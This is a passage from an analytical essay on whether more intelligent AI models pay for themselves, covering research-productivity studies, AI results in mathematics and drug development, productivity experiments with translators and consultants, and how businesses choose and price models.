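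As in Benjamin Jones's model of research, the tasks are complements, so the slow ones hold back the whole. If AI can do a share a of the tasks, then even unlimited compute cannot raise research output above

1 / (1 − a)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human researchers produce alone. Tadepalli's main estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.61. The table applies his formula for research output to two amounts of AI labour, measured as the number of human researchers whose work the available compute could replace on the tasks AI can do. Output without AI is 1.

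| Share of tasks AI can do | 10 AI researchers per human | 1,000 AI researchers per human |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 207 |
| 99% | 11 | 959 |

When AI can do only half the tasks, running a hundred times as many copies raises output by about a third. When there are only ten AI researchers per human, extending AI from 90 to 99 percent of tasks adds almost nothing to output, because the same compute has to cover more work.

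Tadepalli uses the model to ask when AI research could keep accelerating without more compute or staff, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. Both capability and efficiency have to improve fast enough. Each time the total research effort so far doubles, efficiency must more than double, and so must the limit that the remaining human tasks place on output. He expresses each requirement as a return greater than one.

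He estimates the return for efficiency at 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. He bases this on the growth of efficiency, about 2.5-fold a year, compared with the growth in staff at leading AI companies, about 2.4-fold. He estimates the return for capability at 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, using METR's time horizon. From the lengths of 96 test tasks, he calculates that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60 percent of the work that only people could do before. Those tasks may not resemble the work inside an AI company, where the last few human jobs might be hard for reasons other than length.

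Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from the range of published estimates. Both conditions held in 49 percent of them. Capability improved fast enough in 85 percent and efficiency in 56 percent. He warns that the 49 percent is not the probability of an explosion, because the data are too poor to estimate that probability. Estimates of how fast efficiency improves differ by a factor of ten, and this input accounts for 45 percent of the uncertainty in the result.

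If either condition fails, AI progress in the model slows but does not stop. Developers could also keep adding compute and staff, which Tadepalli holds fixed to isolate the effect of software. His result therefore concerns whether gains in intelligence add enough research effort to produce further gains, as in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile analogy. He does not estimate whether customers would pay for the next model.

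His estimates also don't settle what superhuman quality is worth. His measure of capability counts only tasks that people can already do. If an AI became better than any human at choosing which ideas to pursue, he would count this as if it had become more efficient at making adequate choices. The example of the first-year students therefore still applies within each task, where enough adequate work can replace brilliant work. Tadepalli acknowledges this and says his model leaves out an explosion driven by superhuman research judgement. He also leaves out the compute that researchers need for experiments, which could be a serious bottleneck.

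### Gains without greater intelligence

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that even if Chollet is right about individual intelligence, machines have other advantages that could still raise productivity enormously. Firms can replicate them by building more robots and data centres. Machine intelligence is also divisible, so a data centre the size of a football field could control a robot the size of an ant.

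The second advantage Smith describes concerns tacit knowledge, the skills that people use but can't write down. The mirrors that the German company Zeiss makes for ASML's chipmaking machines are so smooth that, if one were as large as Germany, its highest bump would be a millimetre high. Smith says nobody at Zeiss knows the whole method, because each employee knows a different set of small tricks. Chinese companies that refine rare earths have built up similar knowledge over forty years. He suggests that a firm could record its workers with smart glasses, gloves and sensors, and that AI could combine the recordings and propose improvements to try.

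This would require a system that could handle far more data than the workers, but it would not have to be cleverer than they are. The factory would still have to test each proposal, and the glass would take just as long to cool. Rivals who caught up with Zeiss would gain a great deal once, but after that they would need new discoveries to improve further. Smith also concedes that firms may have less reason to develop new methods if they can copy one another's more easily.

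The third advantage Smith describes is the most speculative. Linguists spent decades looking for simple laws of human communication with little success, and then language models learned to write fluently without anyone fully understanding how. Smith suspects that other subjects, perhaps including economics and the behaviour of plasma, also follow what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for a person to grasp but not too chaotic to use. He doubts that Chollet's external tools would be enough here, because a group of people can use a pattern only if they can simplify it enough to explain it to one another, which a single machine doesn't have to do.

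Language may be an unusually favourable case because people had already written an enormous amount of text for models to learn from. Plasma physicists have no comparable archive, and measurements from a reactor cost far more to collect than web pages.

Two of Smith's examples, replication and tacit knowledge, are reasons to expect large economic gains from AI, but a firm could get most of those gains by running existing models in more places, so they give developers little reason to train a more intelligent model. Cloud laws, another of his examples, could give developers a reason. If a larger model can find regularities that a smaller one misses, as has happened with language, extra copies of the smaller model would not be a substitute, and customers who need those regularities would have to pay for the larger one.

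## What added intelligence has been worth in science

A model that finds patterns its predecessors missed could be especially valuable in science, where a single discovery can benefit everyone. But the number of researchers behind each advance has risen for decades, and people often take this as a sign that extra intelligence achieves less than it used to.

### More researchers for the same progress

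In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as a field's rate of improvement divided by the number of people working on it. If 100 researchers raise crop yields by 2 percent a year, and a later generation needs 200 to do the same, research productivity has halved. They estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the average income of male graduates. The table shows some results from their 2017 working paper.

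| Field | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | 18-fold |
| Corn seed | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | 52-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| Heart disease | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | 25-fold |
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | 41-fold |

For chips, progress means doubling transistor density every two years. For heart disease, it means years of life saved, and research effort means the number of published clinical trials. Across the US economy, research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to keep growing at the same rate. But cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s before it declined, and cotton research became more productive over the whole period if you include work on pests and weeds.

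Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that exponential growth is an odd standard for calling ideas "harder" to find. Each doubling of chip density adds as many transistors as all the earlier doublings combined. Density rose about three-million-fold between 1971 and 2014, so the number of transistors added per researcher each year rose more than 100,000-fold. As with AI task lengths, whether returns appear to rise or fall depends on the unit. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

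"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" also shows that returns can diminish for decades without falling below cost. To keep up the pace of improvement, the number of researchers had to grow by about 15 percent with each doubling of chip density, and about tenfold with each doubling of productivity in the economy as a whole. Demand for better chips grew so fast that companies kept paying for the research even as its productivity fell 18-fold.

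The study tracks what happens as problems get harder and research staffs grow. It does not compare people of different ability, so it does not show that cleverer researchers would achieve less. Suppose an ordinary researcher has a 50 percent chance of solving a typical problem within a year, and an exceptional one has a 90 percent chance. Once the easy problems are gone, the chances fall to 1 percent and 10 percent. Both researchers have become much less productive, but the exceptional one used to achieve less than two ordinary ones and now achieves as much as ten. Whether the exceptional researcher's advantage is now worth more money depends on the value of the harder problems, since the gap between their chances has shrunk from 40 percentage points to 9.

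Bloom and his colleagues weight researchers by salary, so a less able recruit on half the usual salary counts as half a researcher. If salaries understate what the ablest people contribute, as the Finnish figures on inventors suggest, part of the measured decline in research productivity could be because exceptional people make up a smaller share of a growing workforce.

### Amodei's five limits

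In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei rejects both the idea that superior intelligence would transform the world within days and the idea that it would add very little. He lists five factors that limit intelligence or complement it:

- **Speed of the outside world.** Many experiments have to wait for cells to grow or for the results of earlier experiments.
- **Need for data.** Particle physicists, who were also Kelly's example, have too few measurements to choose between their theories.
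- **Intrinsic complexity.** Chaotic systems stay unpredictable however clever the forecaster.
- **Constraints from humans.** Laws, habits and governments slow down even technologies that work, such as nuclear power.
- **Physical laws.** Nothing travels faster than light, and a computation needs a minimum of energy for each bit it erases.

Amodei expects these factors to limit intelligence severely at first and less so later, because intelligence "increasingly routes around" them. Scientists might learn to run experiments in a dish that now require live animals, design a better particle accelerator, or persuade regulators to simplify trials. He treats only physical laws as absolute limits. He expects intelligence to ease the other bottlenecks by increasing the supply of whatever is scarce.

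His main evidence comes from biology, where he estimates that about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering cells, drives more than half of progress. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck. Many came from small projects that nobody had thought promising, and he believes some could have come years earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool.

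That example is weaker than it looks. Researchers noticed the repeating DNA sequences in 1987, but no experiment confirmed that they protect bacteria from viruses until 2007, and biologists didn't identify a molecule that the standard gene-editing method depends on until 2011. A genius in 1990 could have suggested those experiments but could hardly have deduced their results. Repeated success may also be partly due to early luck, as in Denrell and Liu's simulation, because a famous discovery brings money and good students.

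Amodei guesses that powerful AI would make such discoveries at least ten times as often and fit 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could fit a century of progress into one year, because some experiments must be done in sequence. The AI he has in mind is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, but it also runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed, so his forecast does not separate the effect of greater intelligence from the effects of more copies and higher speed.

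Amodei is less optimistic about intelligence beyond that level. A LessWrong post, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, quotes a footnote in which he expects AI to keep getting smarter quickly but to have less effect than people imagine, because of "decreasing marginal returns to intelligence". He therefore accepts a version of the argument's first premise, though he expects the decline to come well above the human level. The post replies that nobody can be confident that most of the bottlenecks he describes are unavoidable.

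### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

Most of Amodei's limits hardly apply to mathematics, where thought is nearly all of the work, and AI made extraordinary progress there in the autumn of 2026. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson describes an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can guarantee even slightly better results than the standard approximations, unless P equals NP. One such problem is splitting a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from 1995 guarantees about 88 percent of the maximum, and the proof means researchers can stop looking for a fast method that guarantees more.

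Three weeks later, OpenAI released an AI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that a logic problem called 3-SAT needs exponential time. Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the refutation came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic says one of its internal models had found the core of a similar algorithm on 16 October without human input.

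The economic value of these results is much harder to see than their scientific importance. The Unique Games proof saves some researchers from a hopeless search but makes no existing program faster. A much faster way to solve 3-SAT could be worth a great deal to companies that design chips or plan schedules, but the theorem guarantees an advantage only on sufficiently large problems, and existing software already solves many industrial cases by exploiting their structure.

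Another result from that month was a faster algorithm for 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. Theorists had assumed that the time required must grow essentially as the square of the list's length. In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992 by simplifying and strengthening a proof from an internal Anthropic model. For a billion numbers, the new exponent saves less than 2 percent of the time, even ignoring any overhead. Halving the time would require a list of about 10^376 numbers, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The result matters because it removes a supposed barrier, and later researchers may lower the exponent much further.

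Useful applications can also take a long time to appear. Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders in 1763, and in 1977 it became the basis of RSA, an encryption method that later protected online payments. Nobody can patent a theorem as such, so a developer that proves one gives most of the value away. But it can sell the ability behind the proof, for example to customers who want to verify that a chip design or software has no errors.

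In mathematics, added intelligence has recently produced more and more, because each new model solved problems that earlier ones could not. No one has shown that this output pays for itself. Human attention may also become a bottleneck. A computer can confirm that a proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to work out which results matter and what to do with them. *No. 027* (Torres, 2026) reports that nine researchers, including Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten, are advising OpenAI on how to release a batch of machine-produced results.

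### Drug development

Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has not sped up drug discovery nearly as much. James Zou, who builds automated virtual laboratories at Stanford, told Hall that robots can perform only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry, and that animal work is much harder to automate.

Trials in people take up most of the time and money spent developing a drug. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade group BIO and its partners, found that a successful drug took an average of 10.5 years to go from first human trial to approval. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimated that companies spent about $1.4 billion for each approved drug, including spending on failed drugs, with $965 million of it going on trials. If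 the work before trials takes five years, an AI that did it instantly would shorten the whole process from 15.5 years to 10.5.

AI could save more by choosing drugs that succeed. In the BIO study, 52 percent of drugs passed Phase I, which mainly tests safety, and 29 percent of those passed Phase II, which gives the first real evidence of whether a drug works. Only 7.9 percent of drugs that entered trials reached the market. *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) found that these drugs passed Phase I 80 to 90 percent of the time and Phase II about 40 percent of the time. The Phase II figure comes from about ten drugs, too few to show an improvement on the industry average.

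If the Phase I success rate rose to 85 percent and nothing else changed, about 13 percent of drugs would reach the market. If the Phase II success rate also rose to 40 percent, about 18 percent would, and companies would need to test about 6 drugs for each approval instead of the current 13. Each successful drug would still spend about ten years in trials.

Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the biological target for the lung drug rentosertib and to design the molecule, and says the drug reached human trials in under 30 months. *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu et al., 2025) reports a 12-week trial with 71 patients. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres in the placebo group. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, and the drug still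 needed larger and longer trials.

Amodei argues that clinical trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work. He is partly right, for a statistical reason. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit, a trial with two equal groups needs roughly 16/d² patients in each, where d is the benefit divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. That is 400 patients per group when d is 0.2 and 25 when d is 0.8. A more intelligent designer who found a drug four times as effective could therefore test it on a sixteenth as many patients. Amodei gives the example of the mRNA vaccines for COVID, which regulators approved in nine months.

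Some delays remain even when an effect is strong. Researchers who want to know whether a drug prevents dementia over ten years may have to wait ten years. Detecting rare harms also requires many patients. If none of 3,000 patients has a particular side effect, doctors can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that it affects fewer than about one person in 1,000.

### What scientists report

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed scientists in the United States and Britain as part of a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The 637 respondents said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put back into research. About 41 percent said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25 percent said it had shrunk. Hall adds that 44 percent thought their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research,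 such as experiments or data collection.

Checking AI's output takes up some of the time it saves. Codreanu told Hall that 89 percent of those who save time spend more than a tenth of it on checking, and 46 percent spend more than a quarter. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026) reports that about half of the respondents also said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work. If so, some of the time saved may go into research that is unlikely to discover much.

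A survey like this can show where scientists feel held up, but it is weak evidence of how much faster science is moving. The respondents came from online panels, which may have attracted heavy users of AI, and they had to estimate how long their work would have taken without it. A growing backlog of untested hypotheses could mean that AI produces good ones faster than laboratories can test them, or that it produces many poor ones. Codreanu told Gamble that the study did not assess their quality, though he suspects many are worth considering.

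The survey also compares having AI with not having it, so it measures the average benefit of having AI, not the marginal return to a more intelligent model. Scientists' expectations are even less informative. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) reports that 98 percent of surveyed scientists expect AI to speed up discovery in their field, but the respondents had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for researchers.

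Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) describes a better test, a randomised trial. The company gave 400 social scientists two months of free access to its coding agent and compared them with a control group. After six months, those given access had started 14 percent more empirical projects than the control group but had not submitted or posted more papers. Many social science papers take longer than six months, so more may follow. Much of the control group also used AI, so the groups differed less than the design suggests. For example, 35 percent of the control group used AI for data analysis, compared with 42 percent of those given free access.

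Forecasts for science as a whole depend heavily on how much laboratory work limits the gains. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, analyses 207,000 research sessions and sets out scenarios for faster research. Radar Digital's article *Anthropic* (2026) reports an estimated gain of about twofold in computational fields with current technology and 16-fold at most, with laboratory work limiting progress in biology and chemistry. These figures are projections from Anthropic, which sells AI to scientists.

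### Choosing what to test

When laboratories are the bottleneck, choosing better which ideas to test can be worth far more than coming up with more of them. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) suggests choosing ideas by how plausible they are, what they would cost to test, and how much uncertainty the results would remove.

Drug companies test compounds on cells and animals before they try them on people, but these tests predict human outcomes imperfectly. In *When Quality Beats Quantity* (2016), Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley modelled the search for a rare successful drug. They found that raising the correlation between test results and human outcomes by 0.1 could help more than testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

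To see why in a simplified case, suppose the true quality of compounds follows a normal distribution and a company develops the one that scores highest on a test. The table gives that compound's average true quality, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Compounds tested | Correlation 0.4 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.30 | 1.62 | 1.94 |
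| 10,000 | 1.54 | 1.93 | 2.31 |

Starting from 1,000 compounds and a correlation of 0.5, raising the correlation to 0.6 helps about as much as testing ten times as many compounds. Raising it to 0.7 helps about as much as testing 200 times as many.

Better prediction can even bring increasing returns. Suppose a drug succeeds only if its true quality is at least three standard deviations above the mean, and a compound's test score is exactly that high. The compound's chance of success then depends on how closely test scores correlate with true quality.

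| Correlation | Chance of success | Drugs tried per success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.5% | 40 |
| 0.5 | 4.2% | 24 |
| 0.6 | 6.7% | 15 |
| 0.7 | 10.4% | 10 |
| 0.8 | 15.9% | 6 |
| 0.9 | 24.6% | 4 |

Each improvement of 0.1 raises the chance of success by more than the one before. A company that can afford to put 100 such compounds through trials would gain about 2 more drugs from the first improvement and about 9 more from the last. But a company that wants only one drug would save 16 attempts from the first improvement and 2 from the last. Returns to better judgement therefore rise for a company that can sell every successful drug, and fall for one that wants a drug for a single disease.

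This is the strongest case in science for paying for a more intelligent model. It also helps explain why research productivity in drug development fell while laboratories became far better at making and screening compounds. Scannell and Bosley suggest that companies had adopted fast tests that predicted human outcomes less well. They add that the most reliable tests tend to become redundant, because once a test has led to good treatments for a disease, companies have less reason to look for more.

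AI can already pick out promising ideas in at least some cases. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* recounts how the microbiologist José Penadés asked the company's Co-Scientist system how certain superbugs spread resistance to antibiotics. Within two days it returned five explanations, and the top one matched an unpublished hypothesis that had taken his team most of a decade. Having the idea at the start could have saved years of work, though the team would still have had to test it. One success is also weak evidence of how often the system's top choice is right.

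In other cases, people still had much of the work to do. According to Torres, about 950 copies of Anthropic's Claude searched a genetic database for 21 hours and found a previously unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. Human scientists did all the laboratory work and had not yet established what the system was for. In *Claude-shaped science* (2026), the physicist Matthew Schwartz describes how Claude found uses for his calculations in ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. The connections were often correct but unremarkable until specialists steered the work towards questions that mattered to them.

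More intelligence may not be enough to raise the correlation in drug development. To learn which results in mice carry over to people, a model needs data from drugs that people have taken, and each new drug takes years to test. Patients also differ in ways that no current test measures, which limits the correlation until someone invents a better test. A smarter model could help invent one, but researchers would still have to check the test's predictions against human trials.

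## What added intelligence is worth to businesses

Most companies use AI for ordinary work, such as translation, writing reports and developing software, rather than for finding new drugs. Economists can measure what a better model adds to this work by giving different models to different workers and comparing the results.

### Merali's experiments

In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) paid 300 professional translators to translate short texts from English into Spanish, Hindi or Arabic, with a bonus for high quality. Some worked without AI, and the others each used one of 13 language models. For every tenfold increase in the model's training compute, translators finished 12.3 percent faster, their grades rose a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale, and their earnings per minute rose 16.1 percent.

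A gain of 16.1 percent makes g equal to 1.161 in the break-even formula, so value grows as compute to the power 0.065. Doubling what a translator produces would take more than 40,000 times the compute. The formula slightly overstates the gains, because Merali fitted a straight line, on which each tenfold increase in compute adds the same 19 cents a minute and therefore a shrinking percentage.

A gain this small pays for a large training run only if the developer has a very large number of users. Suppose a professional produces work worth $100,000 a year, and a step in intelligence adds $16,100 to it. Suppose also that the developer collects a tenth of that gain for one year, until rivals catch up. A step that costs $1 billion then needs about 620,000 users to break even. If each later step adds the same amount but costs ten times as much as the last, the next three need 6.2 million, 62 million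 and 620 million users. The last figure is almost four times the number of people who work in the United States. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* makes the same general point, that developers need wide deployment to break even because their upfront costs are so large.

The gains also went mainly to weaker translators. A tenfold increase in compute cut the time per task by 21 percent for the slower half and by 5 percent for the faster half. If other professions follow this pattern, better models help the highest-paid workers least.

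Merali ran a second experiment with more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers, whose tasks took about 26 minutes on average. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) reports that access to any of the 13 models raised earnings per minute by 81 percent before bonuses, while each year of progress in the models cut task time by 8 percent. Having AI at all therefore helped much more than having a model one year newer. The annual cut was about 11 percent for analysis and writing. It was about 5 percent, too small to distinguish from zero, for agentic tasks, which take several steps with outside tools such as a spreadsheet and email.

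Merali attributes 56 percent of the yearly improvement to more compute and the rest to better algorithms, but the data barely support this split. A tenfold increase in compute was associated with a 6 percent cut in task time, and chance would produce a difference at least that large about 31 percent of the time even if compute had no effect.

From these results, Merali estimates that AI could raise US productivity by about 20 percent over the next decade. The calculation multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects (19.9 percent), labour's share of their cost (57 percent) and an average productivity gain of 175 percent. But the method, which comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu, requires using the share of cost saved, which can't exceed 100 percent. A worker who becomes 2.75 times as productive saves 64 percent of the labour cost, which lowers the estimate to about 7 percent. About 5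 percentage points of that would come from everyone using the models in the experiment, and the other 2 would come from better models. Two percent of US GDP is about $600 billion a year, so a small gain per worker can be worth a lot across the whole economy.

### Work that a model can finish alone

Both experiments had a person in charge of every task, which hides much of what intelligence could be worth. For the analysis and writing tasks in the second experiment, Merali also had experts grade the answers models gave without human help. Each tenfold increase in compute raised these grades by half a point out of 7. The best models averaged above 6, while people without AI averaged 3.5.

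People who used a model averaged about 4.35, whichever model they had. They improved the weaker models' answers but made the strongest models' answers worse. Any submission graded 5 or higher earned double pay, so many people with the strongest models would have earned more by submitting the answer unchanged. The models' own answers were still getting better, but the people using them lost the improvement, so an economist who looked only at the assisted workers would wrongly conclude that extra intelligence had stopped improving quality.

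A high average grade doesn't mean that a business can rely on every answer. Suppose a task costs a firm $50 in staff time, checking a model's answer costs $20, and an unnoticed mistake costs $1,000. Suppose also that checkers catch every mistake, and that staff then do those tasks by hand. The table shows the firm's average cost per task, excluding the price of the model.

| Answers that are correct | Cost with checking | Cost without checking |
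|---|---|---|
| 40% | $50.00 | $600 |
| 80% | $30.00 | $200 |
| 95% | $22.50 | $50 |
| 98% | $21.00 | $20 |
| 99% | $20.50 | $10 |
| 99.9% | $20.05 | $1 |

A model that is right less than 40 percent of the time is worth nothing to this firm. Between 40 and about 98 percent, each extra point of reliability saves 50 cents a task. Beyond 98 percent, the firm can stop checking the work, and each extra point saves $10, twenty times as much. An experiment in which a person checks every task would miss these larger savings, because it can measure only the costs with checking. Those costs have little further to fall once reliability reaches 98 percent. The saving can't exceed $50 a task, so returns eventually level off.

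The less a mistake costs, the less accurate a model has to be before a firm can stop checking its work. If an unnoticed mistake costs $100 instead of $1,000, the firm can stop checking once the model is right 60 percent of the time. A model might therefore be reliable enough to write product descriptions unchecked but not to approve contracts.

People who disagree about the demand for intelligence often have different tasks in mind. The "good enough" view is that most business tasks need only moderate intelligence, so customers will soon refuse to pay more for a smarter model. The threshold view is that customers will pay far more once models can do long tasks reliably enough to take on whole jobs. In the example, the "good enough" view fits the firm whose mistakes are cheap, and the threshold view fits the firm whose mistakes are expensive.

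### What buyers choose

Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied how businesses choose among models. They used data from Microsoft's cloud service Azure and from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can access hundreds of models. They compared the models using an index of benchmark results that runs from 0 to 100.

Open models, whose creators publish the trained weights so any company can run them, cost about 90 percent less than closed models with the same index score. Yet their share of the tokens on OpenRouter rose from about 25 percent in January 2025 to 45 percent in August, then fell back to 25 percent by December. Either the index doesn't measure some abilities customers care about, or customers will pay a lot for privacy, support or a familiar name.

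Nagle and Yue (2025) also used OpenRouter data and found that closed models supplied about 80 percent of tokens at six times the price of open ones. On those figures, closed models received about 96 percent of spending. OpenRouter handles less than 1 percent of the market and attracts many start-ups, so large companies may divide their spending differently.

Many closed models are small and cheap, so not all spending on closed models is a premium for the highest intelligence. In December 2025, about nine-tenths of the tokens on OpenRouter came from models that scored 60 or less on an intelligence index, although the best model scored above 70. Each additional point was associated with a price about 3.9 percent higher. At that rate, a model scoring 70 would cost nearly three times as much as one scoring 44, the median score in use.

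The full range of prices is far wider. Lightsource's *rent the model own the evals* lists OpenAI's premium reasoning service at $180 per million output tokens and DeepSeek's V4 Flash at $0.28, a 640-fold difference. In *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, Du (2026) found that the price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years, while flagship prices showed no clear decline. This is partly because Du defined a flagship as a model costing more than $5 per million input tokens, so any flagship whose price fell below that left the category.

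Customers choose different levels of intelligence for different work. Models used for programming had an average score of 51, compared with 47 for science, 37 for trivia and 32 for translation. Merali's translators earned more with better models, but businesses that buy translation through OpenRouter choose some of the weakest models. Customers also don't always pay most where mistakes are expensive. They paid an average of $1.40 per million input tokens for work on search engine rankings and only $0.16 for legal work.

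Demirer and colleagues also estimated the price elasticity of demand at about −1.1, which means a seller that cuts its price by 10 percent sells about 12 percent more tokens and earns about the same revenue. They compared companies that host the same open model, so some of the extra sales came from competitors. Total demand probably responds less in the short run, though it may respond more over several years as firms find new uses. The estimate doesn't measure what customers would pay for a smarter model, because every seller in the comparison offered the same model.

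Upgrades are better evidence on that question. The median score of the models in use rose from 30 to 44 during 2025, while the average price per token stayed about the same. In a 2026 version of the paper in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis report that the price of intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. They write that firms responded to falling prices by moving to better models, in passages reproduced in the newsletter post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

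If the level of intelligence available in January 2025 had been good enough, firms could have kept using it and paid much less. Some of the rise may have come from a changing mix of customers, since programming uses the strongest models and made up nearly half of all tokens by late 2025. Upgrading can also cost almost nothing extra. Claude 4 Sonnet was priced about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet when customers moved much of their work to it from the older model, so the switch shows only that they valued the improvement at more than zero. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a cheap, fast model well short of the frontier, seems to have brought in new usage without taking much from other models.

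### Good enough for how many tasks

By 2026 some large customers were moving work to cheaper models. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese account of a Financial Times report, the dating company Tinder raised its forecast of the year's AI bill from about $1 million in January to $10 million by July. Its technology chief, Vinay Kuruvila, said frontier models were already capable enough for about 90 percent of the company's tasks. Tinder has begun sending some requests from ordinary users to open models.

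The telecommunications company AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. It runs about 40 percent of its AI work on open models and plans to raise that share to 70 percent within a year. PYMNTS's *AT&T Slashes AI Costs by Adopting Model Routers and Open Source* (2026) reports that the company cut the cost of coding and some other tasks by up to 56 percent with software that sends each request to a cheaper model where possible. If open models cost AT&T 90 percent less than closed ones, they now account for only about 6 percent of its spending on models. Moving to 70 percent would halve what it pays for closed models if the amount of work stayed the same. But the amount is growing, and Holmes's *AT&T is Using Open Source Models to Curb Anthropic Bills* reports that the company expects its employees' spending on Anthropic and OpenAI to stay flat.

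Harvey, which sells AI software to lawyers, is a harder case for the threshold view, because legal mistakes are expensive and its customers might be expected to insist on the best model. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50 percent to minus 50 percent by June, as its direct costs rose from 50 cents to $1.50 for each dollar of sales. The margin became positive again after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Harvey's customers evidently weren't paying enough to cover the cost of the earlier models, and specialised training seems to have replaced some of the general intelligence Harvey had been buying.

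These companies had the largest bills and the most reason to switch, so they may not be typical. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) found that many firms were testing open models but few large companies had adopted them widely. Habit may explain part of this. In mid-2025 about half of the firms on Azure used only one model in a given month, and most of the others did over 90 percent of their work with one. A firm that sends everything to one model has to choose one that can handle its hardest tasks, so it overpays for the easy ones. As more firms sort their requests by difficulty, developers will lose that extra income even if the hard tasks are as valuable as ever.

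Open models can also hold down prices without winning many customers. Patience (2026) argues in *Patience on AI* that their existence limits what the leading developers can charge. According to The Information's *Open Source, Model Price Cuts Keep AI Costs Under Control*, speakers at an industry conference said that both open models and cheaper releases from Anthropic and OpenAI had helped customers control their costs.

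The "good enough" view is probably right about the number of tasks, but that number is a poor measure of their value. If 10 percent of a company's tokens come from a model that costs ten times as much per token as its usual one, those tokens make up more than half of its bill. Kuruvila's remark is also about the tasks Tinder has now. Companies don't usually count work that no model can yet do, such as running a whole project without supervision, among their AI tasks.

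Programming gives the threshold view its best support. Programmers use the most intelligent models on OpenRouter and switch quickly when a better one appears. The jump Willison noticed in November 2025 is also what this view would predict. Programmers can also check answers cheaply by running tests. If checking costs $1 instead of $20 in the earlier example, a model that is right only 40 percent of the time already saves $19 a task. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks like these, where people can verify the result, and on open-ended ones.

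Outside programming, evidence of completed work is less encouraging. Anthropic gave its coding agent to social scientists, who started more projects but had not finished more papers. METR's time horizon has grown rapidly, but it measures the length of tasks that AI completes only 50 percent of the time. At that rate, the firm in the table would save only $5 on each $50 task, and it would still have to check everything. Businesses that want to hand over a whole job need to know the length of tasks that AI can complete 98 or 99 percent of the time, which is much shorter.

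Merali's agentic results seem to be only limited evidence against the threshold view. Better models helped least with the longest chains of steps, but participants used an ordinary chat window with few tools, which Merali warns may understate what the models could do. The tasks also took less than an hour, so the experiment couldn't test what happens when a model becomes able to finish a week's work.

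### Slow adoption and low value

AI has spread quickly, but it has not yet changed national productivity much. In *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets*, Fruits and Stout (2026) note that nearly 40 percent of American adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024, a faster start than personal computers or the internet had. They still consider a measurable gain in national productivity an open question. Noah Smith similarly described productivity growth in mid-2026 as decent but unremarkable.

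National productivity would rise only slightly even if AI were very useful to the people who use it. Suppose a quarter of workers use AI for a tenth of their hours and become 81 percent more productive in those hours, as in Merali's second experiment. National output per hour would rise by about 2 percent, probably over several years. Another year of model progress would add about 0.4 percent, which ordinary changes in the economy could easily hide. Productivity statistics therefore can't yet show whether the marginal return to intelligence is high or low.

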